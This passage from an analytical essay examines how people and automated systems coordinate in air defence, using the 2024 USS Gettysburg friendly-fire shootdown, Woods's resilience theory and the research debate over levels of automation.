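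The neighbour needs spare capacity. If it can also check six tracks per minute and already has four, it can accept only two more, and the first crew's backlog still grows by one per minute. Handing over a track also takes time. If the neighbour can accept three tracks per minute but each handover takes the first crew five seconds, the first crew loses 15 seconds of every minute and can check only four and a half tracks. It still has six to check, so its backlog grows by one and a half per minute.

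The crew could instead spend only six seconds on each track, which would let it handle ten per minute with no backlog. This may be sensible if most tracks are easy to identify, but it leaves less time for the doubtful ones. Saturation can therefore cause more mistakes without creating a backlog that people would notice.

*Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) describes the theory as ten "proto-theorems" in three groups. One group covers how a unit manages its own risk of saturation. Another covers networks of units, in which neighbours can add to or reduce the capacity of a unit in trouble. The remaining group covers constraints such as a unit's limited view of the situation and its mistaken estimates of its own capacity.

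Woods describes three ways systems break down. In decompensation, a system uses up its capacity and responds too slowly to keep pace, like the crew with the growing backlog. Units can also work at cross-purposes, each pursuing its own goals in a way that makes things harder for the others. Finally, people can get stuck in outdated approaches, using a method even as evidence against it builds up.

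The Tornado shootdown fits the idea of cross-purposes better than that of overload, since nothing in the official summary suggests that the battery had too many tracks to check. The return procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were, so the Tornado crew followed the rules for returning aircraft while the Patriot crew followed the rules for self-defence. The neighbouring battery lent the isolated one some capacity by relaying its messages, but the Patriot crew still lacked an adequate picture of the airspace.

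### Whether the theory could fail a test

The Tornado case fits easily into one of Woods's patterns. The Army's continued trust in Patriot, after tests had shown it misclassifying aircraft, would also fit the pattern of outdated approaches. If almost any failure matches at least one of three broad patterns, a match is weak evidence for the theory.

Most of the evidence Woods cites comes from case studies of hospitals, military campaigns and organisations that run large computer systems. Some studies describe people who found extra capacity as their system became more brittle, and others the failures that followed when such capacity ran out. Some of the computing organisations accept small failures during normal operations to learn which skills and tools help people recover. These studies make the theory plausible, but researchers usually knew how each case had ended before judging how much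 capacity there had been.

Moerman and colleagues call their study a first attempt to assess the theory. They examined the V250, a high-speed train that began running between Amsterdam and Brussels on 9 December 2012 after years of delay. The trains went out of service on 17 January, after ice caused one to lose a base plate and others had repeated problems. The researchers took 430 items of evidence from videos, reports and internal memos, narrowed them to 176, and compared those with patterns derived from the ten proto-theorems.

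Most of the patterns matched. For example, the railways had little experience with high-speed trains and wanted to pass on the risk, so they bought the trains under a contract that made the manufacturer responsible for both design and construction. But the contract also limited their ability to monitor and influence the work, so they could not prepare early for problems with running and maintaining the trains.

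This is weak support for the theory. Moerman and colleagues chose the V250 as an example of failure and did not compare it with a train whose introduction had gone well. They also followed methodological advice to avoid very subtle patterns, which makes a match less open to dispute but also easier to find. A successful project might have matched many of the same patterns.

The definitions also make the theory hard to test. Woods defines brittleness as having too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. If investigators conclude that a system had too little because it collapsed, the theory can only explain collapses after they happen. His claim that every system will face events beyond its limits is also hard to disprove, because a system that has never failed may not have met such an event yet. The growing backlog in the example follows from arithmetic, so it would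 be true even if the theory were wrong.

If someone measures capacity before a surprise, Woods's theory can make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. An army could record how much spare time each crew has during exercises and how quickly neighbouring units take over work. It could then give all the crews a situation they hadn't been told about. The theory implies that crews with more spare capacity and quicker help would lose less performance, even if their scores in routine drills were no better. If drill scores or years of experience predicted the results just as well, the theory would add little. Until researchers run tests like this, the theory is more useful as a guide to what to measure than as an established explanation of why systems fail.

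### Machine learning and the edge

The planner in the 1994 experiment and the Patriot software of 2003 both failed because of rules or assumptions that people had given them. Machine learning has removed some of these limits, since a model can learn from examples to recognise patterns that nobody could write down as rules. Layton and colleagues thought a computer could not feasibly reason about events as complex and uncertain as the weather. But weather services now run many versions of a forecast from slightly different starting conditions, and a planning program could test a route against all of them.

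The limits of a learned model are often harder to find than those of a system with written rules. An engineer who read Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles could have worked out that a descending Tornado with no IFF reply might meet them. A learned classifier has no such list of criteria, so testers have to look for its limits by trying different cases.

Overall accuracy can hide consistent failure on rare cases. Suppose one track in 1,000 is a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF, and a classifier gets every one of these wrong. These errors lower its overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. If the test data contain no such aircraft, the measured accuracy doesn't fall at all.

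Many models give a confidence score with each answer, and a low score could warn a crew to take more care. But the scores may be reliable for objects like those in the training data and misleading for something new. A model that can answer only "aircraft" or "missile" has to classify a stray balloon as one or the other, and it may do so with high confidence.

Users may also fail to notice when a machine has reached the edge of its competence. Misleading AI output led both the nurses in the 2025 study and the medical students in the 2026 trial to make errors, although neither group resembled an experienced weapon crew.

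The law of stretched systems implies that a more accurate model could leave a crew less able to handle the remaining failures. If headquarters responded to better software by sending the crew in the backlog example six tracks per minute instead of four, the crew would have no spare capacity, and a surge of three extra tracks per minute would immediately start a backlog.

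## What the loop image leaves out about coordination

An overloaded missile battery can hand tracks to its neighbour only if both crews know which ones are being transferred. If each crew thinks the other is checking a track, nobody checks it. The usual picture of the loop omits such problems because it shows one person and one machine, while most decisions to fire a weapon involve several of each. The crew of a warship defending an aircraft carrier may depend on their own radar, a radar aircraft overhead, data from other ships and a flight schedule written on the carrier.

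### Joint activity and common ground

Joint activity is work whose participants depend on one another's actions and must coordinate them. Two musicians playing a duet are engaged in joint activity because each has to adjust to the other, while two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms are not. The example comes from *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), which extended the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to other kinds of teamwork.

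People who work together usually have an unspoken agreement to cooperate, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. They accept some inconvenience for the joint work, correct misunderstandings when they notice them, and tell the others before they drop out. Suppose Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would alone and avoid complicated shortcuts. If a friend made the arrangement and the two drivers never confirmed it with each other, Bob might see Alice turn down several side streets, conclude she was lost, and go his own way. Alice might then circle back to look for him.

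Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that participants share and must keep up to date to coordinate. Some of it comes from their training and the conventions of the work, some from what has happened so far, and some from what they can see now. Common ground lets participants be brief. A relay runner who says "stick" doesn't need to explain that the next runner should reach back for the baton. But anyone who joins partway through has missed the earlier events, and somebody has to tell them what happened.

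Common ground also lets people interpret silence. If a lookout always calls when a boat approaches, the rest of the crew can take silence to mean no boat is coming. They may be wrong if the lookout's radio has failed and they don't know it.

A shared display does not guarantee common ground. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, by Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), describes an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large screen meant to give everyone the same picture. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he had to do an aide's job and call to check.

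Klein and colleagues developed these ideas by studying relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high-school football teams, where the partners are all people. The ideas are awkward to apply to a radar, which has no intentions and can't agree to anything. *Ten Challenges* accepts that no machine that existed or was expected at the time could take full part in such an agreement.

### Observability, predictability and directability

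A machine can't promise to warn people or adapt to what they do, so its designers have to provide for both in other ways. Three qualities matter most.

Observability means that people can see what a machine is doing. People can often guess what a colleague is thinking by imagining the same situation, but this seldom works with machines, so they need to see the machine's state and any signs of trouble. An air-defence display might, for example, distinguish aircraft that have failed to answer an IFF query from aircraft that the ship can't query because its own equipment is faulty. Otherwise, a fault on the ship can make a friendly aircraft look suspicious. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds when a reading crosses a fixed threshold, but *Ten Challenges* warns that such alarms tend to come too early and too often, or too late.

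Predictability means that people can foresee what a machine will do and plan around it. A more adaptable machine may perform better alone but be harder to work with, because its actions are harder to predict. Suppose two ships are defending a carrier against one missile from the north and one from the south, and software chooses the northern ship's target. If the southern crew know that the software always targets the nearest missile, they can leave the northern one to it. If an update makes the software weigh other factors as well, the crew may no longer be able to tell which missile it will choose, and both ships might fire at the same one.

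Directability means people can change what a machine does in time for the change to matter. Suppose friendly aircraft will return through a corridor between 2:00 and 2:20. A ship's crew could set the defense system not to engage anything in that corridor for those twenty minutes while it kept defending the ship from other directions. If they could only switch the whole system on or off, they would have to choose between endangering the aircraft and leaving the ship exposed. An enemy missile might also come through the corridor, so the crew would need a quick way to cancel the restriction. *Ten Challenges* recommends rules like this, which people can change without rewriting the software.

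Christoffersen and Woods originally named two qualities, observability and directability, and counted the ability to see what a machine will do next as part of observability. In an article on robots as teammates, Jonker, van Riemsdijk, Sierhuis and other researchers list predictability separately. The distinction is useful because a display can show exactly what a machine is doing and still give little idea of what it will do next.

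All this coordination takes time. A crew under attack can't confirm every fact with every partner, so experienced teams save effort by relying on common ground. This gets them into trouble if something they take for granted is no longer true.

### The shootdown by USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both aircraft were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its command investigation on 4 December 2025.

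The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Truman's strike group, which consisted of the carrier and the ships and aircraft operating with it. The cruiser's crew had little practice working with the rest of the group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. It rejoined the Truman in the Red Sea on 18 December.

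On 21 December the Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. Nobody from the Gettysburg helped plan the attack, and sailors in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which its crew fights, did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The air wing's plan for defending the group did not reach every unit involved.

The times in this table are in GMT, three hours behind local time, and come mainly from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025):

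| Time on 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The Truman launches its aircraft. |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network connecting ships and aircraft, is down. |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike aircraft to defend the group. |
| Shortly before 11:25 p.m. | The aircraft are returning to the carrier while the Gettysburg's watch changes. |
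| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two F/A-18s. |
| 11:25 to about 11:30 p.m. | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop firing. |

The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. The strike group then spent several hours under attack. It shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

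Several sources of information failed at about the time the aircraft came back. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar, and the cruiser's IFF was malfunctioning. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on duty didn't know the IFF wasn't working. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

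The returning jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft, including the second jet. Its crew saw the Gettysburg launch a missile and at first thought it was aimed at a drone. They ejected after the missile turned towards them. The second jet's crew saw the explosion, then watched another missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

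Accounts of the second missile differ. AP reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while The Washington Times (2025) reported that the missile deactivated. The jet's crew described the missile's motor burning out before it passed them and exploded in the water. If sailors stopped the missile, they reversed one of the two decisions, though other accounts don't mention this.

The investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness", meaning a poor grasp of events around him, and that his team couldn't help him regain awareness. They judged his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information he had, and said people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. It is unclear whether he lost his post because of the shootdown. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) announced his replacement that January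 without calling it a dismissal, and The Washington Times noted that he had completed a standard two-year tour.

The captain decided to fire, so this was a human-in-the-loop engagement. His decision was deliberate, unlike the 2003 case in which mode confusion may have led a Patriot director to fire at an F/A-18.

### What a missing IFF reply means

Sailors told the investigators that the Gettysburg's IFF had several intermittent faults, including old replies that stayed on the screen and replies that the system failed to match with shared radar tracks. Equipment that works some of the time can mislead people more than equipment that has clearly failed, because they keep using it.

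A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on knowing about such a fault. Let *p* be the share of contacts of this kind that are friendly, and *r* the chance that a friendly aircraft's reply reaches the screen. Assume that enemy missiles never produce a friendly reply. The chance that a contact without a reply is friendly is then

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)].

The table gives the result for two beliefs about how many friendly aircraft are still in the air and three about the IFF:

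| | Screen shows 98% of friendly replies | Screen shows 50% of friendly replies | Screen shows none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of these contacts are friendly | 2% | 33% | 50% |
| One in 20 is friendly | 0.1% | 2.6% | 5% |

A team that thought almost every aircraft had landed and trusted its IFF would put the chance that the contact was friendly at about one in a thousand. With the same contact, screen and skill, the team would put it at one in three if they knew that aircraft were still returning and that the screen was missing half the replies.

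Correcting only one of the beliefs would not have been enough. A team that knew about the returning aircraft but trusted its IFF would still have put the chance at only 2%, and a team that knew about the fault but thought the aircraft had landed would have put it at 2.6%. Correcting each belief required a different source. The air wing knew which aircraft were still out, while knowledge of the IFF fault had to come from the equipment or the sailors who had used it earlier.

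The real team had other evidence. The Washington Times quotes the investigation as finding that "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft to be friendly. The calculation therefore can't show that firing was reasonable, but it shows how two ordinary mistakes could together make a missing reply look almost conclusive.

### The links that failed

At least six links in the strike group failed that night or in the preceding weeks:

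| From | To | What failed to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Air wing | Cruiser's watch team | When and how the aircraft would return |
| Returning aircraft | Cruiser | Reliable identification by IFF or Link 16 |
| IFF equipment and earlier users | Sailors on duty | The fact that the IFF was not working |
| Cruiser's watch team | Captain | An accurate picture or a firm challenge |
| Cruiser | Senior commanders | Proper reports of recurring equipment faults |
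| Pilots and strike group staff | Cruiser | A timely order to stop firing |

A loop drawn around the captain and his console captures only part of the IFF failure. Its arrow from the machine to the captain shows that he receives information, but he also needed to know whether he could trust it. The other failures began with people and equipment outside the loop.

The change of watch was a weak point because the arriving sailors had missed earlier events and needed to hear about the faults, the reassigned aircraft and the reduced radar coverage while the aircraft were coming back. A landing helicopter would normally have little to do with identifying jets, but that night it reduced the cruiser's view of the sky just as the radar aircraft that could have helped fill the gap was having trouble. Someone who knew about only one of these problems might reasonably have thought the other systems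 would make up for it.

After the first launch, the problem was directability. At 11:25 the strike group's staff lawyer saw signs that a supposed missile was a friendly aircraft, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. The battle watch captain still took almost five minutes to intervene. The two shots came about a minute apart, so an order to prevent the second would have needed to reach the ship much faster. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped it.

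The March 2026 shootdown of three US F-15Es over Kuwait may turn out to be a comparable case. Early reports disagree about what fired at the aircraft, so it isn't clear which crews and equipment to examine. Without published findings, the losses aren't evidence for or against a coordination problem.

### Whether training and maintenance explain the shootdown

The Navy mainly stressed training and teamwork. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists as contributing causes too little training between the Gettysburg and the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone, including a superior, seems about to make a mistake. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million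 correcting faults in the Aegis combat system.

These causes could explain the shootdown without a theory of joint activity. A well-practised team with working equipment would probably have recognised its own aircraft. Navy officials told TWZ the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, more than 30 of which had taken part in sustained combat. If the fault was that widespread, it can't by itself explain why this cruiser fired on friendly jets.

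The Aviationist goes further and writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the radar and IFF faults described in the same article. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, blamed both equipment and training. He told Task & Purpose that the faults could have led the crew to misidentify aircraft, and that the sailors were not proficient enough for their jobs.

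Much of the training the Navy found lacking was in coordination. Sailors on the cruiser and pilots on the carrier might all have been good at their own jobs without knowing one another's routines. A strike group official told the investigators that the exercise was too short to discover that something didn't work and try another approach. The Navy and the cognitive systems engineers therefore agree about much of what went wrong, though the Navy doesn't describe it in terms of common ground.

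They may disagree more about the remedy. Longer exercises would help crews learn what their partners are likely to do and when to challenge them. But if knowledge of a fault depends on a tired sailor remembering to mention it at the end of a watch, better training will reduce omissions but not eliminate them. A display that showed when the IFF was unreliable would help every watch, even a badly trained one. It might be difficult to build, because the system would have to detect an intermittent fault before it could report it.

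Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) says the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This criticism is only partly fair. The sailors on duty didn't know the IFF was failing at that moment, but others on the ship knew that it often failed. The investigators thought the captain could have understood and reduced the risk. He might have warned every watch to treat a missing reply as weak evidence, but he could have done little about the planning meetings his ship did not attend or the exercise someone else had cut short.

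The investigators also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. This supports the Navy's emphasis on people speaking up, but the person about to fire doesn't necessarily have the information that others in the group hold. The staff lawyer recognised the mistake only in the minute when the shooting began. Investigators could later put together what everyone had known, which no one in the group had been able to do that night.

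Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the report, counted himself among those at fault, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency. Each fault may have looked manageable to the people dealing with it, so the combined danger was easiest to recognise at his level, if the reports reached him. TWZ says information about the system failures did not go up the chain of command properly.

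### Whether several loops would be enough

A defender of the loop image could draw several connected loops, as engineers routinely do for industrial plants. One loop might connect the captain with his weapons, another the watch team with the radar and IFF, a third the strike group's staff with its ships, and a fourth the air wing with its aircraft. Such a diagram would have shown that the cruiser needed the air wing's plan for returning aircraft, and someone might have asked who was responsible for sending it.

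Such a diagram can become too large to use. Among *n* people, teams or machines there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. One operator and one machine form one pair, but eight participants form 28. Most pairs will not need a link, so whoever draws the diagram has to decide which ones matter. They could easily leave out the connection between the helicopter's landing and the identification of aircraft, because it mattered only while the radar coverage was reduced.

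The diagram would also need to change during the night. Link 16, a planned connection, went down for three hours, and the IFF remained in use while giving unreliable information. A drawing made before the deployment would have shown both as working. A live diagram of which links were down would give crews some of the observability the critics want. The arriving watch would still have to look at it, and the brigade commander's phone call shows why putting information on a shared screen may not be enough.

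Adding loops is a reasonable way to improve the picture, but it makes the usual categories harder to apply. The captain was in the loop. The admiral, who could stop an engagement but did not have to approve it, was closer to being on the loop. The pilots had no control over the missiles, but they were the first to know for certain that the ship was firing at the wrong target.

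## The case against levels of automation, and the case for them

The loop categories give a weapon one of three labels. A scale of levels can make finer distinctions, and by 2012 parts of the US armed forces had spent a lot of time and money using such scales to plan their unmanned vehicles. In July 2012, a Defense Science Board task force advised the Department of Defense to "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy" (*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, 2012).

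The task force complained that the services made too little use of proven automated functions, such as automatic landing and route planning, and it thought that arguing about levels was one reason.

### Why the Board wanted to drop levels

According to the task force, the problem began when planners misread Sheridan's scale. Sheridan intended it to describe how a person and a machine were working together at a given moment. Planners treated the levels as stages of engineering progress, each harder to reach than the one below, and assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission.

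They then wrote development plans whose milestones were things the computer could do. The task force thought these plans produced brittle designs because they didn't start from the job that crew and vehicle had to do together. The services needed extra people to fill the gaps.

Levels also encouraged commanders to imagine machines escaping human control. The task force answered that no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because although somebody decides where to send every weapon, that person may be unable to stop it afterwards.

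The task force proposed that, instead of using levels, designers ask whose work each automated function changes, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, how the division of work shifts between the start, middle and end of a mission, and what the whole system gives up in return for each improvement. US drones illustrate the last question. Planners had expected to run 20 patrols, but demand grew to 85, day and night, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. The aircraft's level of automation would have been the same at 20 patrols as at 85.

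The task force called this framework a candidate for the department to refine, and offered no evidence that programmes using the framework did better. Woods was a member of the task force, so his 2013 article with Bradshaw, which praised the recommendation, is not an independent endorsement. The task force also kept more of the old thinking than its advice suggests, because it still described autonomy as a single scale, a continuum without steps from complete human control to high-level supervision.

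The framework reached the department's research planners. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry, repeated it three years later, though its appearance on a slide is weak evidence that anyone used it to design a vehicle.

### One engagement at several levels

The task force wrote that a system can be at more than one level at once. In an invented example of this, a missile battery has fired at contact A and is still dealing with contacts B and C. The table compares two versions of the battery at that moment, using the steps of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

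| Function | First battery | Second battery |
|---|---|---|
| Search for new contacts | 7: finds them and tells the crew | 7: finds them and tells the crew |
| Identify B | 4: suggests a label, which the operator may enter | 6: enters a label unless the operator objects in time |
| Prioritise B and C | 6: ranks them unless the operator objects in time | 4: suggests a ranking, which the operator may enter |
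| Fire at B | 5: fires if the operator approves | 5: fires if the operator approves |
| Abort the missile flying towards A | 1: the operator decides without help | 1: the operator decides without help |

Both batteries use steps 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so they have the same average (4.6), median, maximum and minimum. Someone who looked only at the decision to fire would put both at step 5, with a human in the loop.

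The two batteries behave differently when the operator is busy. Suppose the software chooses the wrong label for 50 of 1,000 contacts. The operator has time to examine 60% of contacts and corrects nine in ten of the wrong labels among them. In the second battery, the operator never examines 20 of the wrong labels and misses the mistake in another three, so 23 stand. In the first battery, a contact that nobody examines gets no label, so only the three missed mistakes stand.

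The first battery's drawback is that it leaves 400 contacts unlabeled, and a hostile aircraft may be among them. A commander could reasonably prefer either battery, depending on whether they worried more about an enemy attack or a crowded sky, and the figure of 4.6 doesn't help them choose.

### The objections to levels

Bradshaw and colleagues object that levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent. Step 6 is much riskier for firing at contacts than for ranking them, because an operator who overlooks a bad ranking can usually correct it a few seconds later, while one who overlooks a bad launch has only the missile's flight time to act. The four-stage model partly addresses this, but its stages describe a single task and have no obvious place for teamwork, such as warning a neighbouring crew that the IFF has failed.

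A higher level also doesn't always mean more automation. Steps 7 to 9 differ only in when the system reports its actions to the human. Whole systems are even harder to compare. The second battery is more automated than the first at identifying contacts but less automated at ranking them, so neither is more automated overall.

One design clearly has more automation than another only if it is at least as high on every function and higher on one. Suppose that two designs each have five functions, and that each function is equally likely to be at any of the ten steps. The chance that the first design is at least as high as the second is 0.55 for one function and

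0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

for all five. Since either design could be the higher one, only about one pair in ten can be ranked. The share would be larger among real designs, because engineers who automate one function often automate others too. But the number of pairs that cannot be ranked grows with the number of functions, and an air-defence system has many more than five.

Another objection is that the effect of automating a function depends on the task, the goals and the circumstances. For instance, the scale doesn't specify how long an operator has to object at step 6. An operator with a minute could call another crew to ask about a contact, but one with three seconds might only have time to read the label, which makes step 6 nearly the same as step 7. Designers can write the time next to the step, but whether it is enough also depends on what else the operator has to do.

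Bradshaw and colleagues think levels encourage people to see simultaneous activities as a sequence. In the first battery, the operator has to label B, check the ranking and decide whether to abort the missile flying towards A. Suppose these tasks take 8, 5 and 10 seconds, and the missile will arrive in 20. The operator has time for any one of them, but all three take 23 seconds, so leaving the abort decision until last makes it three seconds too late. Even a separate level for each function would not reveal this, because the problem is that one operator has to do all three before the missile arrives.

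Their final complaint is that levels do too little to help designers turn an analysis of people's work into software. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe questions that arose in planning highly automated nuclear plants. Should operators deal with many small automated agents or with one that coordinates the rest? Should one crew member handle all exchanges with the automation, or should everyone be able to follow them? They found no useful answers in the research on levels. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that design guidance "was never intended in the original paper" of 1978.

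Two more objections in the 2013 article are that levels do not cover how partners can support one another's work and do not require a machine to be usable or understandable. A defender could fairly answer that no scale measures everything. These omissions do harm mainly when an official or engineer treats a level as a complete description of a system.

### The exchange of 2018

In March 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on models of how people work with automation. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, who had been running experiments on levels of automation since the 1990s.

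Kaber defended levels of automation but accepted some criticisms of the research on them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he agreed that individual experiments had given inconsistent results and that the usual models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He wanted researchers to spend less time on artificial laboratory tasks. He still wanted to keep levels and make them more detailed, arguing that they are convenient and that researchers have nothing better to offer designers.

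A good practical argument for levels of automation is that designers have to decide how much to automate before there is anything to test, and a rough scale lets them compare options and borrow results from other fields. Jamieson and Skraaning prefer building prototypes and testing them in realistic work. This should give better answers about a particular design, but the answers come later and cost more.

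Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly is not handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They doubt that more detail would help, because predicting performance from levels would take huge amounts of data on how people do each task under each arrangement, and they don't believe researchers will ever have the resources to collect it. They also mock the idea that the approach is still in its infancy after 65 years. This is a little unfair, since they count from Fitts's list of 1951, and Sheridan and Verplank published their scale only in 1978.

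Both sides appeal to the experience of engineers. Kaber pointed to the levels of driving automation that SAE, an engineering standards organisation, had adopted for cars. Jamieson and Skraaning note that SAE's scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. A car's ability to brake by itself in an emergency therefore doesn't affect its level.

Their examples come from aviation and oil drilling. Several airlines began with a policy that defined fixed levels of cockpit automation, then dropped it after using it in training and operations. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, and the combinations did not form a single order. At a drilling workshop in 2014, a speaker from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone in the audience found the scales useful, and nobody said yes. One audience's silence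 is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is stronger because they had tried fixed levels in practice.

Other contributors wanted to repair the approach. Wickens, who had helped devise the four-stage model, argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that both simpler and more elaborate versions of it could address some of Kaber's doubts. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) agreed with Kaber and called for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and more observation of people at work.

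### What 18 experiments found

Much of the argument depends on a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. They combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level at the same stage, automation at a later stage, or both. Because of the ordering problem, they could not rank a system with a high level at an early stage against one with a low level at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments involved such a comparison.

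Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that results always rose with automation, and −1 means that they always fell. They then averaged the correlations:

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
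| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help while it worked and to hurt when people had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and individual experiments had conflicting results.

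The correlations show how consistently results rise or fall, but not by how much, and a designer needs to know how much. Let *g* be the gain from extra automation in an engagement where it works, *l* the loss in one where it fails, and *f* the share of engagements in which it fails. The extra automation is worthwhile if

(1 − *f*) × *g* > *f* × *l*.

If automation fails once in 100 engagements, it is worthwhile unless the loss from a failure is more than 99 times the gain from a success. That might rule out automation where a failure means shooting down a friendly airliner and a success saves two seconds, but perhaps not where those two seconds are needed to stop a ballistic missile. The meta-analysis doesn't provide the failure rate, the loss or the gain.

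Six experiments in the meta-analysis compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped to choose an action. The trade-off looked much sharper in these experiments, with the degree of automation correlating at 0.68 with performance while the automation worked and at −0.90 with performance after it broke down. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a breakdown would be serious. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had suggested in 1995 that medium levels of automation were best, but the meta-analysis found no level below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

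The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the correlations listed for each experiment, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The correlations in those two were −0.82 and −1, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both.

Separate evidence supports keeping people involved in the decision to fire. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. The study recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot on the basis of measured performance as well as moral or legal grounds.

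*Teammates Instead of Tools* compared four levels of autonomy in teams that included several automated agents. Participants correctly identified significantly fewer targets when working manually than when the agents acted with their consent or subject to their veto. The level of autonomy accounted for about 13% of the variation in performance.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment on breakdowns, in which 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the automation found the conflicts and moved one of the aircraft itself. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the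 same six. Students with the less automated version resolved the missed conflicts faster.

This result fits the lumberjack effect, and the test was much larger than most single laboratory studies. But the students had learned the task that day, and the automation failed on one conflict in five, far more often than a professional would expect.

A breakdown in these experiments also differs from Patriot's failure in 2003. The meta-analysis mainly measured failure by how well people did a task by hand after the automation had stopped doing it. Patriot kept working but gave its crews wrong labels. Crews had to doubt a label before they could know that they had to act, which is already clear to anyone who notices a breakdown. Some of the 18 experiments looked at whether people followed bad advice, but the meta-analysis counted those errors as a sign of poor situation awareness, where the average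 effect was smaller and less certain.

### Testing the trade-off on professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. They set the results of those four beside an early result of their own, from licensed nuclear operators in a simulator that reproduced a whole control room. The correlations have the same meaning as before, and a dash means that they list no result:

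| Participants | Performance while automation works | Performance after a breakdown | Awareness of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their speciality | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Military personnel on a futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | 1 |

The nuclear experiment compared four levels of automation for operating procedures. More automation made no significant difference to performance or workload, but operators were more aware of the situation with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the increase in awareness as a large effect. It accounted for 30% of the variation that other factors in the experiment left unexplained.

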